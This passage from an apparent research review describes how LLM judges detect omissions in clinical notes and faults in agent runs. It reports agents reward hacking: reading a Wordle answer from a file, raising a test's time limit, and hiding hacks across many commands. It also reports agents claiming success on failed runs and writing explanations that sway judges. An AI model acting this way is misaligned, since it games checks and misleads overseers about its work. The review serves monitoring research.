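In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this task. They gave 14 models a text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and code changes, and the two versions together averaged 5,000 tokens. A short program could solve the task perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an F1 of 71.2%, and GPT-4o had 42.0%.

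Three of the models were also tested on finding inserted lines. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. The inserted lines came from Harry Potter, so they probably stood out more than ordinary extra lines would. This may exaggerate the difference between finding inserted lines and finding omitted ones.

Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each part of a text to the others, because a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. An evaluator can't do this with a real output, because placing the markers requires knowing what is missing. Reasoning helped less, raising Claude's score to 69.6% and Gemini's from 63.6% to 71.2%, and it used about 8,000 extra tokens per text.

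### Building notes with a known omission

To test judges on clinical notes, Fox and colleagues needed notes that were certain to be missing a particular fact. They couldn't assume that clinicians' own notes were complete. They audited 98 of these, from two public collections of acted or simulated consultations, and every one had at least one significant discrepancy with its transcript. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. This doesn't mean that the clinicians wrote bad notes, because a language model did the auditing by a strict standard and the notes in the first collection are brief by design.

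The researchers therefore started from the transcripts. Without seeing any note, a model listed the facts each transcript establishes, and three more model calls checked the list for unsupported or trivial items. On 27 consultations that already had a list of facts written by people, this method recovered 646 of the 650 facts. A model then corrected the existing note to match the new list. The corrected note served as the clean version, and the flawed version was the same text with one fact removed, added or altered.

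Removing a fact completely from a clinical note was hard because about a third of the facts appear in more than one place. Of 126 attempts at complete removal, only 71 passed verification. Of the 55 that failed, 29 left some trace of the fact and 28 made the note read unnaturally (some did both). Some attempts failed because the target combined several facts.

The evaluation set contains 495 of the 500 pairs in the final collection. In 150 pairs, the missing fact appears nowhere in the flawed note. In 86, part of it remains, and in 57, the whole fact still appears elsewhere in the note. The other 202 pairs have added or altered content.

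### Eight judges that read the whole note

The main judge, GPT-5.4, received the complete transcript and note in each request. Fox and colleagues varied whether it checked only that the transcript supports the note or also checked for important omissions. They also varied the answer format (yes/no or a score from 0 to 10) and the number of answers used (one or eight combined). In the table, the two middle columns show how often the judge scored the flawed note below its clean twin (0.5 is chance). The last two show how often it flagged single notes.

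| What the judge checks | Answer | Added or altered content | Omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
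| Support and completeness | Yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Four of these designs included no question about omissions, so it isn't surprising that they missed them. The other four did include one, but scored only 0.54 to 0.63. No design was useful on single notes. Two caught about 40% of the omissions, but they also flagged nearly a third of the clean notes.

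Fox and colleagues ran all eight designs without reasoning and limited answers to 1,024 tokens, to match the budgets of evaluations in real use. A stronger judge in the same arrangement may do better. When they repeated two of the designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro at its minimal reasoning setting, the better one reached 0.683 on omissions and 0.961 on added or altered content. It flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission and 2.1% of the clean ones.

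People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors, whether omissions or false statements.

### Wording, voting and prompt optimisation

Asking eight times instead of once raised the score on omissions by 0.05 at most. To test the effect of prompt wording, Fox and colleagues used a judge from their own company, Composo, which sells evaluation tools. The judge's prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered the judge's score from 0.518 to 0.505. Adding an instruction to report significant omissions raised the score to 0.556. The judge then flagged 25.6% of the notes with an omission, up from 16.4%, but it also flagged 12.1% of the clean ones.

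They also tried GEPA, a program in which one model reads a judge's mistakes and rewrites its prompt, keeping the versions that score better. In the main test, GEPA chose between prompts using 20 consultations, and the researchers kept another 47 for a final check. The best new prompt for a whole-note judge scored 7.3 points higher than the original on the 20 consultations, but only 0.4 points higher on the 47. The first result alone looked like clear progress, so anyone who optimises a judge's prompt should also set aside unseen cases to check it.

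### List the facts, then check each one

What helped was to replace "Is anything missing?" with questions about particular facts, much as Gavel's checklists do for lawsuits. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that works as follows:

1. One call reads only the transcript and lists about 39 facts, such as an allergy to clindamycin.
2. A second call removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest.
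3. A third call receives the note and the list, and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. If any facts are marked absent, a fourth call looks for them again. It can overturn a verdict only by quoting the passage that contains the fact.

The pipeline flags a note if any critical fact is missing. On the 47 unseen consultations, this rule found 20.6% of the omissions. An average over all the facts, with the same false-alarm rate, found 7.6%, because one missing fact out of 38 barely changes an average.

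The other successful method is a single prompt from an earlier GEPA run. It tells the judge to make a mental inventory of the important facts in the transcript and then check the note for them. The prompt performed poorly when the judge had no room to reason. With high reasoning effort and up to 12,000 tokens, the judge gave most clean notes exactly 10 out of 10, so any lower score could count as a flag.

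The table compares the two methods on the evaluation set.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Critical omissions found | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarms on clean notes | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
| Score on pairs with added or altered content | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 per run |

The figures for the single prompt come from a majority vote over three runs, which would cost about $0.14 per note. Individual runs found 38.6% to 41.0% of the omissions, with 6.2% to 9.8% false alarms. The pipeline is also cheaper when several notes share a transcript, because it can reuse the list of facts.

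The pipeline raises fewer false alarms, and each flag identifies the fact the clinician should look for. But a list of facts that should be in a note doesn't help much in detecting invented ones, so the evaluator needs a second judge to check for added content.

### Narrow questions or smaller pieces?

Both methods give the judge the complete note, so splitting up the output can't explain the improvement. Fox and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing several arrangements on 131 omissions from the unseen consultations.

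| What the judge does | Reasoning | Score on omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the note one score | None | 0.570 |
| Gives one score, with a list of facts in the prompt | None | 0.634 |
| Gives one score | High | 0.670 |
| Gives one score, with a list of facts in the prompt | High | 0.699 |
| Follows the single prompt from GEPA | High | 0.669 |
| Marks each listed fact present or absent | None | 0.786 |

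Having the list accounts for about a third of the difference between the first row and the last. The rest seems to come from having to give a verdict on every fact. In the last row, the judge gave all its verdicts, about 39 per note, in a single call without reasoning. This is good evidence that decomposed grading can work within one call.

It also helps explain why asking about one sentence at a time, with the whole text in view, worked so well in translation. Separate requests may be unnecessary if the judge must give an answer for each sentence. But the judge in the last row received only the note and the list, without the transcript that the others read, and the shorter input may have contributed to its advantage.

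The questions have to be about specific facts. G-Eval, which rates several general qualities separately, scored only 0.568 on omissions in the evaluation set. A judge with a checklist of about 25 items scored 0.647, and one that checked about 62 facts scored 0.817.

The single-prompt result is weaker evidence for listing facts, because the plain request for one score did equally well (0.670) with the same reasoning budget. Fox and colleagues didn't test whether the plain request would also give clean notes a perfect score, which would allow a simple flagging rule. Results from Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that it might. With a plain request and minimal reasoning, flagging every score below 10 found 44.9% of the omissions, with 9.6% false alarms.

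The pipeline might also have an unfair advantage, because the researchers built the test in much the same way, by listing facts from the transcript. But the judge that checked 62 facts used different prompts and a different model to list them, and it did about as well as the pipeline on the unseen consultations. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best whole-note judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. However, this is a small sample, and the physician is one of the study's authors.

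### A fact that survives elsewhere

Both methods fail to detect that a fact was left out of one part of a note when another part still states it. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single prompt flagged four, about the same rate as for clean notes, although it caught 53.3% of omissions when the rest of the note had no trace of the missing fact.

Suppose the examination section no longer records a swollen calf, but the assessment says that the swelling suggests a blood clot. The correct answer to whether the note contains the fact is still "yes". This is the least harmful kind of omission because a careful reader can still find the fact, but a doctor who looks only at the examination findings will miss it. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the surviving statement was under a different heading.

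Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section for the facts that belong in it. Isolated-segment judging could help here, because a judge that sees only the examination section can't count a fact that appears only in the assessment. A judge with the whole note could make the same check if the question named the section. Neither approach has test results yet.

### Real notes from AI scribes

Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. A separate review had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found no errors in the other 174.

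| Judge | Omission notes flagged | Other notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight whole-note designs | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt, one run | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The methods flag far more notes here because real notes leave out more facts. The pipeline marked 2.0 facts per note as absent, compared with 1.1 in the constructed set. Some of the flags on the 174 notes may be correct, so the last column may overstate the false alarms.

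With its threshold lowered to flag only scores below 8, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the omission notes and 5.2% of the others. An evaluator would have to find a suitable threshold for each scribe, since the false-alarm rate under the original rule ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. In 34 of the 45 omission notes that the pipeline flagged, it named a fact that the separate review had also found missing, according to an approximate comparison of the wording.

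### Do newer models still miss omissions?

In the tests by Fox and colleagues, more reasoning improved detection of both omissions and added or altered content, but the gap between the two widened. Only 20 pairs with added or altered content were available for this comparison.

Larger models can seem better at finding omissions because they report more of them, whether or not anything is missing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked models to review answer keys with items wrongly inserted or left out. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters caught inserted items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A 72-billion-parameter model had a ratio of only 2.3, but it also proposed about five times as many unnecessary additions to keys that were already complete. For GPT-5.1, the ratio of raw detection rates was between 1.4 and 1.5.

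A judge may also fail to flag a gap because it can fill the gap itself. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a judge with 26 billion parameters flagged 29.3% of worked solutions containing an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a required step deleted. The judge was asked whether the answer follows, so accepting a solution is reasonable when the missing step is obvious from the rest. An evaluator who wants every step shown has to ask the judge to check for that.

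Models also overlook missing parts of images. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested models on pictures with an essential part edited out, using questions about that part. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly reported the part as not visible in 46.9% of the edited pictures, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 54.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 70.1%, compared with 97.6% for people. The models may have answered from what such objects normally look like. If judges of text do the same, a judge asked about a specific missing fact could still mark it present because such texts usually include it. Requiring a quotation for every fact marked present would guard against this, but the pipeline for clinical notes requires one only when it overturns a verdict of "absent".

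## Agent runs whose final report hides a fault

An agent's final report can hide a fault by leaving it out, like the skipped eligibility check in the refund example, or by stating something false, like the charity agent's claim about the March till files.

An agent can go further and fabricate evidence that its work was sound. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent playing Wordle that reads the answer from a file and then makes up plausible guesses. A judge that sees the whole run can notice that the agent opened the file, but the guesses alone give no reason for suspicion.

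A judge must see the agent's steps to notice a fault that the report omits. To notice a false statement in the report, it must also compare that statement with the steps. If the agent has arranged its output to mislead, the judge must do this while reading the agent's innocent explanation.

### Planting faults in correct runs

Mohammadi tested judges on a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. A fixed script produces a correct run in six steps. It identifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund or escalates the case, and replies. The simulation allows a refund without an eligibility check, so a run can reach the correct outcome through a faulty process.

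To plant a fault, a program makes one edit to a correct run and replays the calls, so every later result is consistent with the edit. There are six types of fault, with 50 runs each:

| Fault | The edit | Final reply | Correct refund or escalation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Unchanged | Yes |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product code that doesn't exist | Unchanged | Yes |
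| Skipped check | Refunds the order total without checking eligibility | Unchanged | Only if a full refund was due |
| Ignored result | Refunds the order total although the check authorised less | Unchanged | No |
| Early stop | Stops before acting and tells the customer to wait | Changed | No |
| Invented promise | Adds a promise that nothing in the run supports | Changed | Yes |

The program made each faulty run by editing a correct run, which Mohammadi calls its clean parent. For the first four types, a judge that sees only the request and the reply receives the same text for both runs, but its recall can still look good. In the first tests, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type, but it flagged their clean parents just as often.

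The judge's recall depended on where the faults were. It flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent escalated because the order was too old, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Skipped checks and ignored results can occur only in runs where a refund is due, so recall was highest for those faults.

### What the judge sees and what it has to do

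In the two-by-two test, Mohammadi published his predictions and then ran the same model as the judge with each combination of view and instruction, using the same answer format throughout. The judge saw either the request and reply alone or all the steps as well. Under one instruction, it had to decide whether the reply resolved the request, and report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. Under the other, it had to decide whether each step followed the desk's procedure.

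In the table, detection is the flag rate on faulty runs minus the rate on their clean parents. The false-alarm rate comes from 141 clean runs.

| Judge sees | Judge's task | False alarms | Detection, reply unchanged (200 runs) | Detection, reply changed (100) | Detection, all faults (300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 22.7% | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 15.6% | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
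| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.84 |

For faults that leave the reply unchanged, neither instruction helped unless the judge could see the agent's steps. When it could, it flagged 69% of these faults under one instruction and 100% under the other, with no false alarms. For faults that change the reply, adding the steps made no measurable difference when the judge was told to check each step.

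The instruction made a difference only when the judge could see the steps. The judge flagged every fault when told to check each step. When told to judge the reply, it still flagged all 100 skipped checks and ignored results, although the reply showed no sign of them, but it flagged only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong tools. Perhaps it treated a wrong refund as relevant to the customer's request and a useless lookup as irrelevant.

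These results come from one fairly small model and runs of only about six steps. A stronger judge might depend less on the exact instruction. In the earlier tests, an 8-billion-parameter model had the opposite problem and flagged 397 of 400 runs, even though it received all the steps and had to check each one. Mohammadi always showed the steps together, so we don't know whether revealing them one at a time would have worked as well.

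### False statements in the reply

The judge did much worse on the invented promises. Detection was 0.18 when the judge checked each step and 0.26 when it judged the reply with all the steps in view. Both instructions included the rule that the agent may tell the customer only what its observations support.

In one run, the reply ended by claiming that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, though no step mentioned one. The judge went through all six steps and decided, with 92% confidence, that the agent had followed the procedure. In that first set of runs, the judge caught all eight promises of a voucher but only one of the other 42 invented promises. By a keyword count, 39 of its 41 explanations for the missed runs discussed the reply, and 11 mentioned the invented content and accepted it, so the judge had not simply overlooked the replies.

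This is a structural flaw, like the charity report's sentence about the March till files. Listing each claim in the reply and asking which step supports it might work better, as checking facts one at a time did for clinical notes, but Mohammadi did not test this.

Planted faults may also be easier to detect than an agent's own. Mohammadi had the same Qwen model act as the agent in 60 runs, and automatic checks found faults in 13, all of them early stops. The judge that checked each step flagged only 6 of the 13, and 4 of the other 47 runs. The seven it missed all ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the other 47. The automatic checks can't detect wrong tools or invented promises, so some of the 47 may be faulty too.

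Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found such replies on a larger scale. On most of the tasks in one customer-service set, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed runs. Five judges with five kinds of prompt identified these runs poorly, with an AUROC of at most 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen faulty run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance.

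According to Advani, the judges relied on confident closing language instead of checking whether the agent had made the changes it claimed. A simple detector based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training set. It may have learned phrases typical of these agents, so an evaluator would have to recalibrate it for others.

### Reward hacking in complete runs

Reward hacking means passing a test while defeating its purpose. For example, an agent told to fix a slow program may instead raise the time limit in the test. The agent can then truthfully state in its final report that all the tests pass.

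Quan and colleagues gave six models 5,021 transcripts and shorter responses from several collections to classify as hacked or clean. The best model had an AUROC of 0.962. The four strongest models that classified the full set were right about 90% to 92% of the time on deception, the category that includes the Wordle example. So a hack may be easy to detect even if the agent tries to hide it, as long as the transcript shows what the agent did.

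The same four models were right in 88% to 96% of cases from most collections, but in only 76% to 83% of cases from the two that contain long runs with tools. The collections also differ in their tasks and types of hack, so length may not be the cause. Quan and colleagues excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens.

They also varied what the judge received while keeping its instructions the same. The table gives AUROC on a fixed set of 800 transcripts.

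| What the judge receives | Qwen Flash | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.977 | 0.816 |
| Transcript without the agent's reasoning | 0.950 | 0.816 |
| Only the agent's reasoning | 0.645 | 0.588 |
| Suspicious excerpts chosen by the judge itself | 0.958 | 0.788 |

Qwen Flash did almost as well with the excerpts as with the full transcript, probably because it had the full transcript when it chose them. When GPT-5 Nano chose the excerpts instead, Qwen Flash's AUROC fell to 0.879. The performance of a judge that reads only part of a run therefore depends on how well that part was chosen.

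### Comparing several runs

A judge may recognise unusual behaviour in a run more easily if it can compare that run with others. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this with 517 coding runs generated by Claude Opus 4.5 and checked by three software engineers. Of these runs, 249 were clean. Judges received the runs singly or in groups of five or ten.

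GPT-5.2 was the best judge, and its macro-F1 rose from 45% with single runs to 63% with groups. Claude Opus 4.5 improved by 34 points in groups of ten. With single runs, everything it flagged was a real hack, but it missed most hacks.

A judge given ten runs may flag more readily on the assumption that some are hacked, so comparison may not explain all of the gain. However, the judges were better at naming the type of hack when clean runs made up 90% of a group than when they made up 25%. This suggests that the clean runs helped by showing what normal work looks like.

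Grouping goes beyond whole-context presentation by showing the judge several complete runs at once. Deshpande and colleagues limited groups to ten runs because some of the models had context windows of only 200,000 tokens.

### Judging an action before its justification

Suppose an agent raises the time limit in a test and explains several steps later that the test machine was unreliable. A judge that sees the whole run at once may accept the explanation and overlook the change. Under incremental reveal, the judge assesses the change before it reads the explanation, which can't alter that first assessment if the evaluator keeps it.

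Some evidence suggests that such explanations influence judges. Deshpande and colleagues examined hacks that the judges had missed and found that the judges often considered a result legitimate because the user in the transcript had accepted it. Judges also tended to excuse a shortcut if the agent had openly acknowledged it. These observations come from a sample of runs, and nobody removed the user's approval to see whether the verdict changed.

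*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that could use tools to inspect an agent's work. The evaluator added a sentence hinting that the agent had failed and changed nothing else. Even a weak hint, from someone who had only skimmed the run, reversed about one in ten of the judges' correct verdicts. The judges gathered the right evidence but reinterpreted it to fit the hint. A final report that claims success might similarly sway a judge toward believing the agent succeeded, though a judge may trust the evaluator more than the agent.

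*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested more directly whether an agent's own words influence the judge, using 2,100 cases in which a coding agent had tried to fix a software issue. The judge received the code change alone, with the agent's final message, or with a message that the same agent had written about another issue. When the change did fix the issue, adding the agent's own message changed the share of correct verdicts by less than half a percentage point. Overall, the results didn't support the prediction that the message influences the verdict. But these were the agents' normal messages, and a message written to mislead the judge might be more persuasive.

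*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that the style of an agent's reasoning can raise a judge's estimate of its success even when the real results barely differ.

Hiding the agent's words can also make detection worse, because those words sometimes reveal the hack. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 3,632 hacked runs and found that a judge's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.92 without the agent's reasoning. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports that the agents in the original runs were instructed to look for hacks and that their reasoning still refers to those instructions, so the 0.97 may be partly an artefact. In the tests by Quan and colleagues, removing the reasoning made Qwen Flash worse at detection but raised the AUROC of a much smaller Qwen model from 0.779 to 0.849.

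None of these experiments varied when the judge reads a justification, so the case for incremental reveal here hasn't been tested directly. The closest evidence is a small comparison by Xia and colleagues, in which judges that saw a run only up to the step in question caught slightly more errors but raised twice as many false alarms. But those errors didn't come with misleading explanations. Incremental reveal also gives no protection when the agent explains itself before it acts, because the judge then reads the explanation first either way.

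A direct test would use hacked runs that include a later justification, and clean parent runs that contain the same kind of explanation. The judge would assess each action before and after reading the explanation. If early assessment works as intended, it should catch more hacks than assessment after the explanation, without flagging more of the clean runs.

### Connecting steps that look harmless

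The main argument for whole-context presentation is that a hack can consist of several steps that each look ordinary. Suppose an agent combines two data files and, 200 commands later, trains a model on the combined file. If one of the files contained the test questions, the model's high score is meaningless, but a judge has to connect the two commands to see this.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes HackBench, a benchmark of 169 runs in which agents did machine learning research and at least one command was part of a hack. A typical run has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of the hack. In 128 of the runs, a model inserted the hack and adjusted the later results to match. The hacks in the other 41 runs occurred naturally.

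The judges received each run whole and had to list the commands that carried out the hack:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

A strong judge can therefore find many hacks in a very long run in a single reading, but it misses more than a quarter of the hacking commands on average. Every run contained a hack, so these scores don't show how often the judges would accuse an honest agent. The judges also never received the same runs in pieces, so HackBench doesn't test whether seeing everything at once helped them connect the steps.

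Li and colleagues found the natural hacks by having GPT-5.6 Sol screen each run in eight chunks, because this configuration had the highest recall in a pilot study. People then checked the results, so false alarms mattered less than they would for a judge working alone. Screening in chunks may have left HackBench with few natural hacks that span several chunks, the kind that whole-context presentation should be best at catching.

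*StepShield* (2026) comes closer to testing the argument by varying how many recent steps a judge was given when checking for harmful behaviour. The judge's score for timely detection was 0.52 with the current step alone, 0.56 with three steps, 0.59 with five and 0.55 with the entire history so far. Some earlier context helped, but more wasn't always better, even in runs of at most 20 steps. The differences are small. The judge was never given later steps, so *StepShield* compares amounts of history under incremental reveal and doesn't test whole-context presentation.

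Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, found that reviewing more planned actions per request led judges to catch more errors but also to reject sound plans more often.

Judges sometimes need to connect steps to find a fault, which is a strong argument against judging segments in isolation. In Mohammadi's runs with a skipped check, every remaining step could look normal by itself, and the judge needed the steps before the refund to notice the gap. The argument is weaker against cumulative reveal, because a cumulative judge would have those earlier steps when it reached the refund. It would lose the connection only if it had to stop at the first flaw or could not revise an earlier verdict. No one has tested whether judges make these connections more reliably in one reading or several.

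### Evidence outside the run

A judge can fail to tell whether a run is faulty even when it sees the whole run. In a test described in *BenchShield* (2026), a model read the task, the agent's run and the outcome, then judged whether the agent had hacked the reward. It was right only 36.4% of the time on 40 runs. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. The sample is too small to show clearly that the judge did worse than guessing, but it plainly couldn't do the task.

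The transcript showed what the agent had attempted, but not whether the attempt affected its score. To determine that, a judge also needs the grader's code and a record of how the grader reached its result. In the example of the altered time limit, the grader might restore the original limit before running the test, so the change would not affect the score. A judge could learn this from the grader's code but not from any part of the agent's run.
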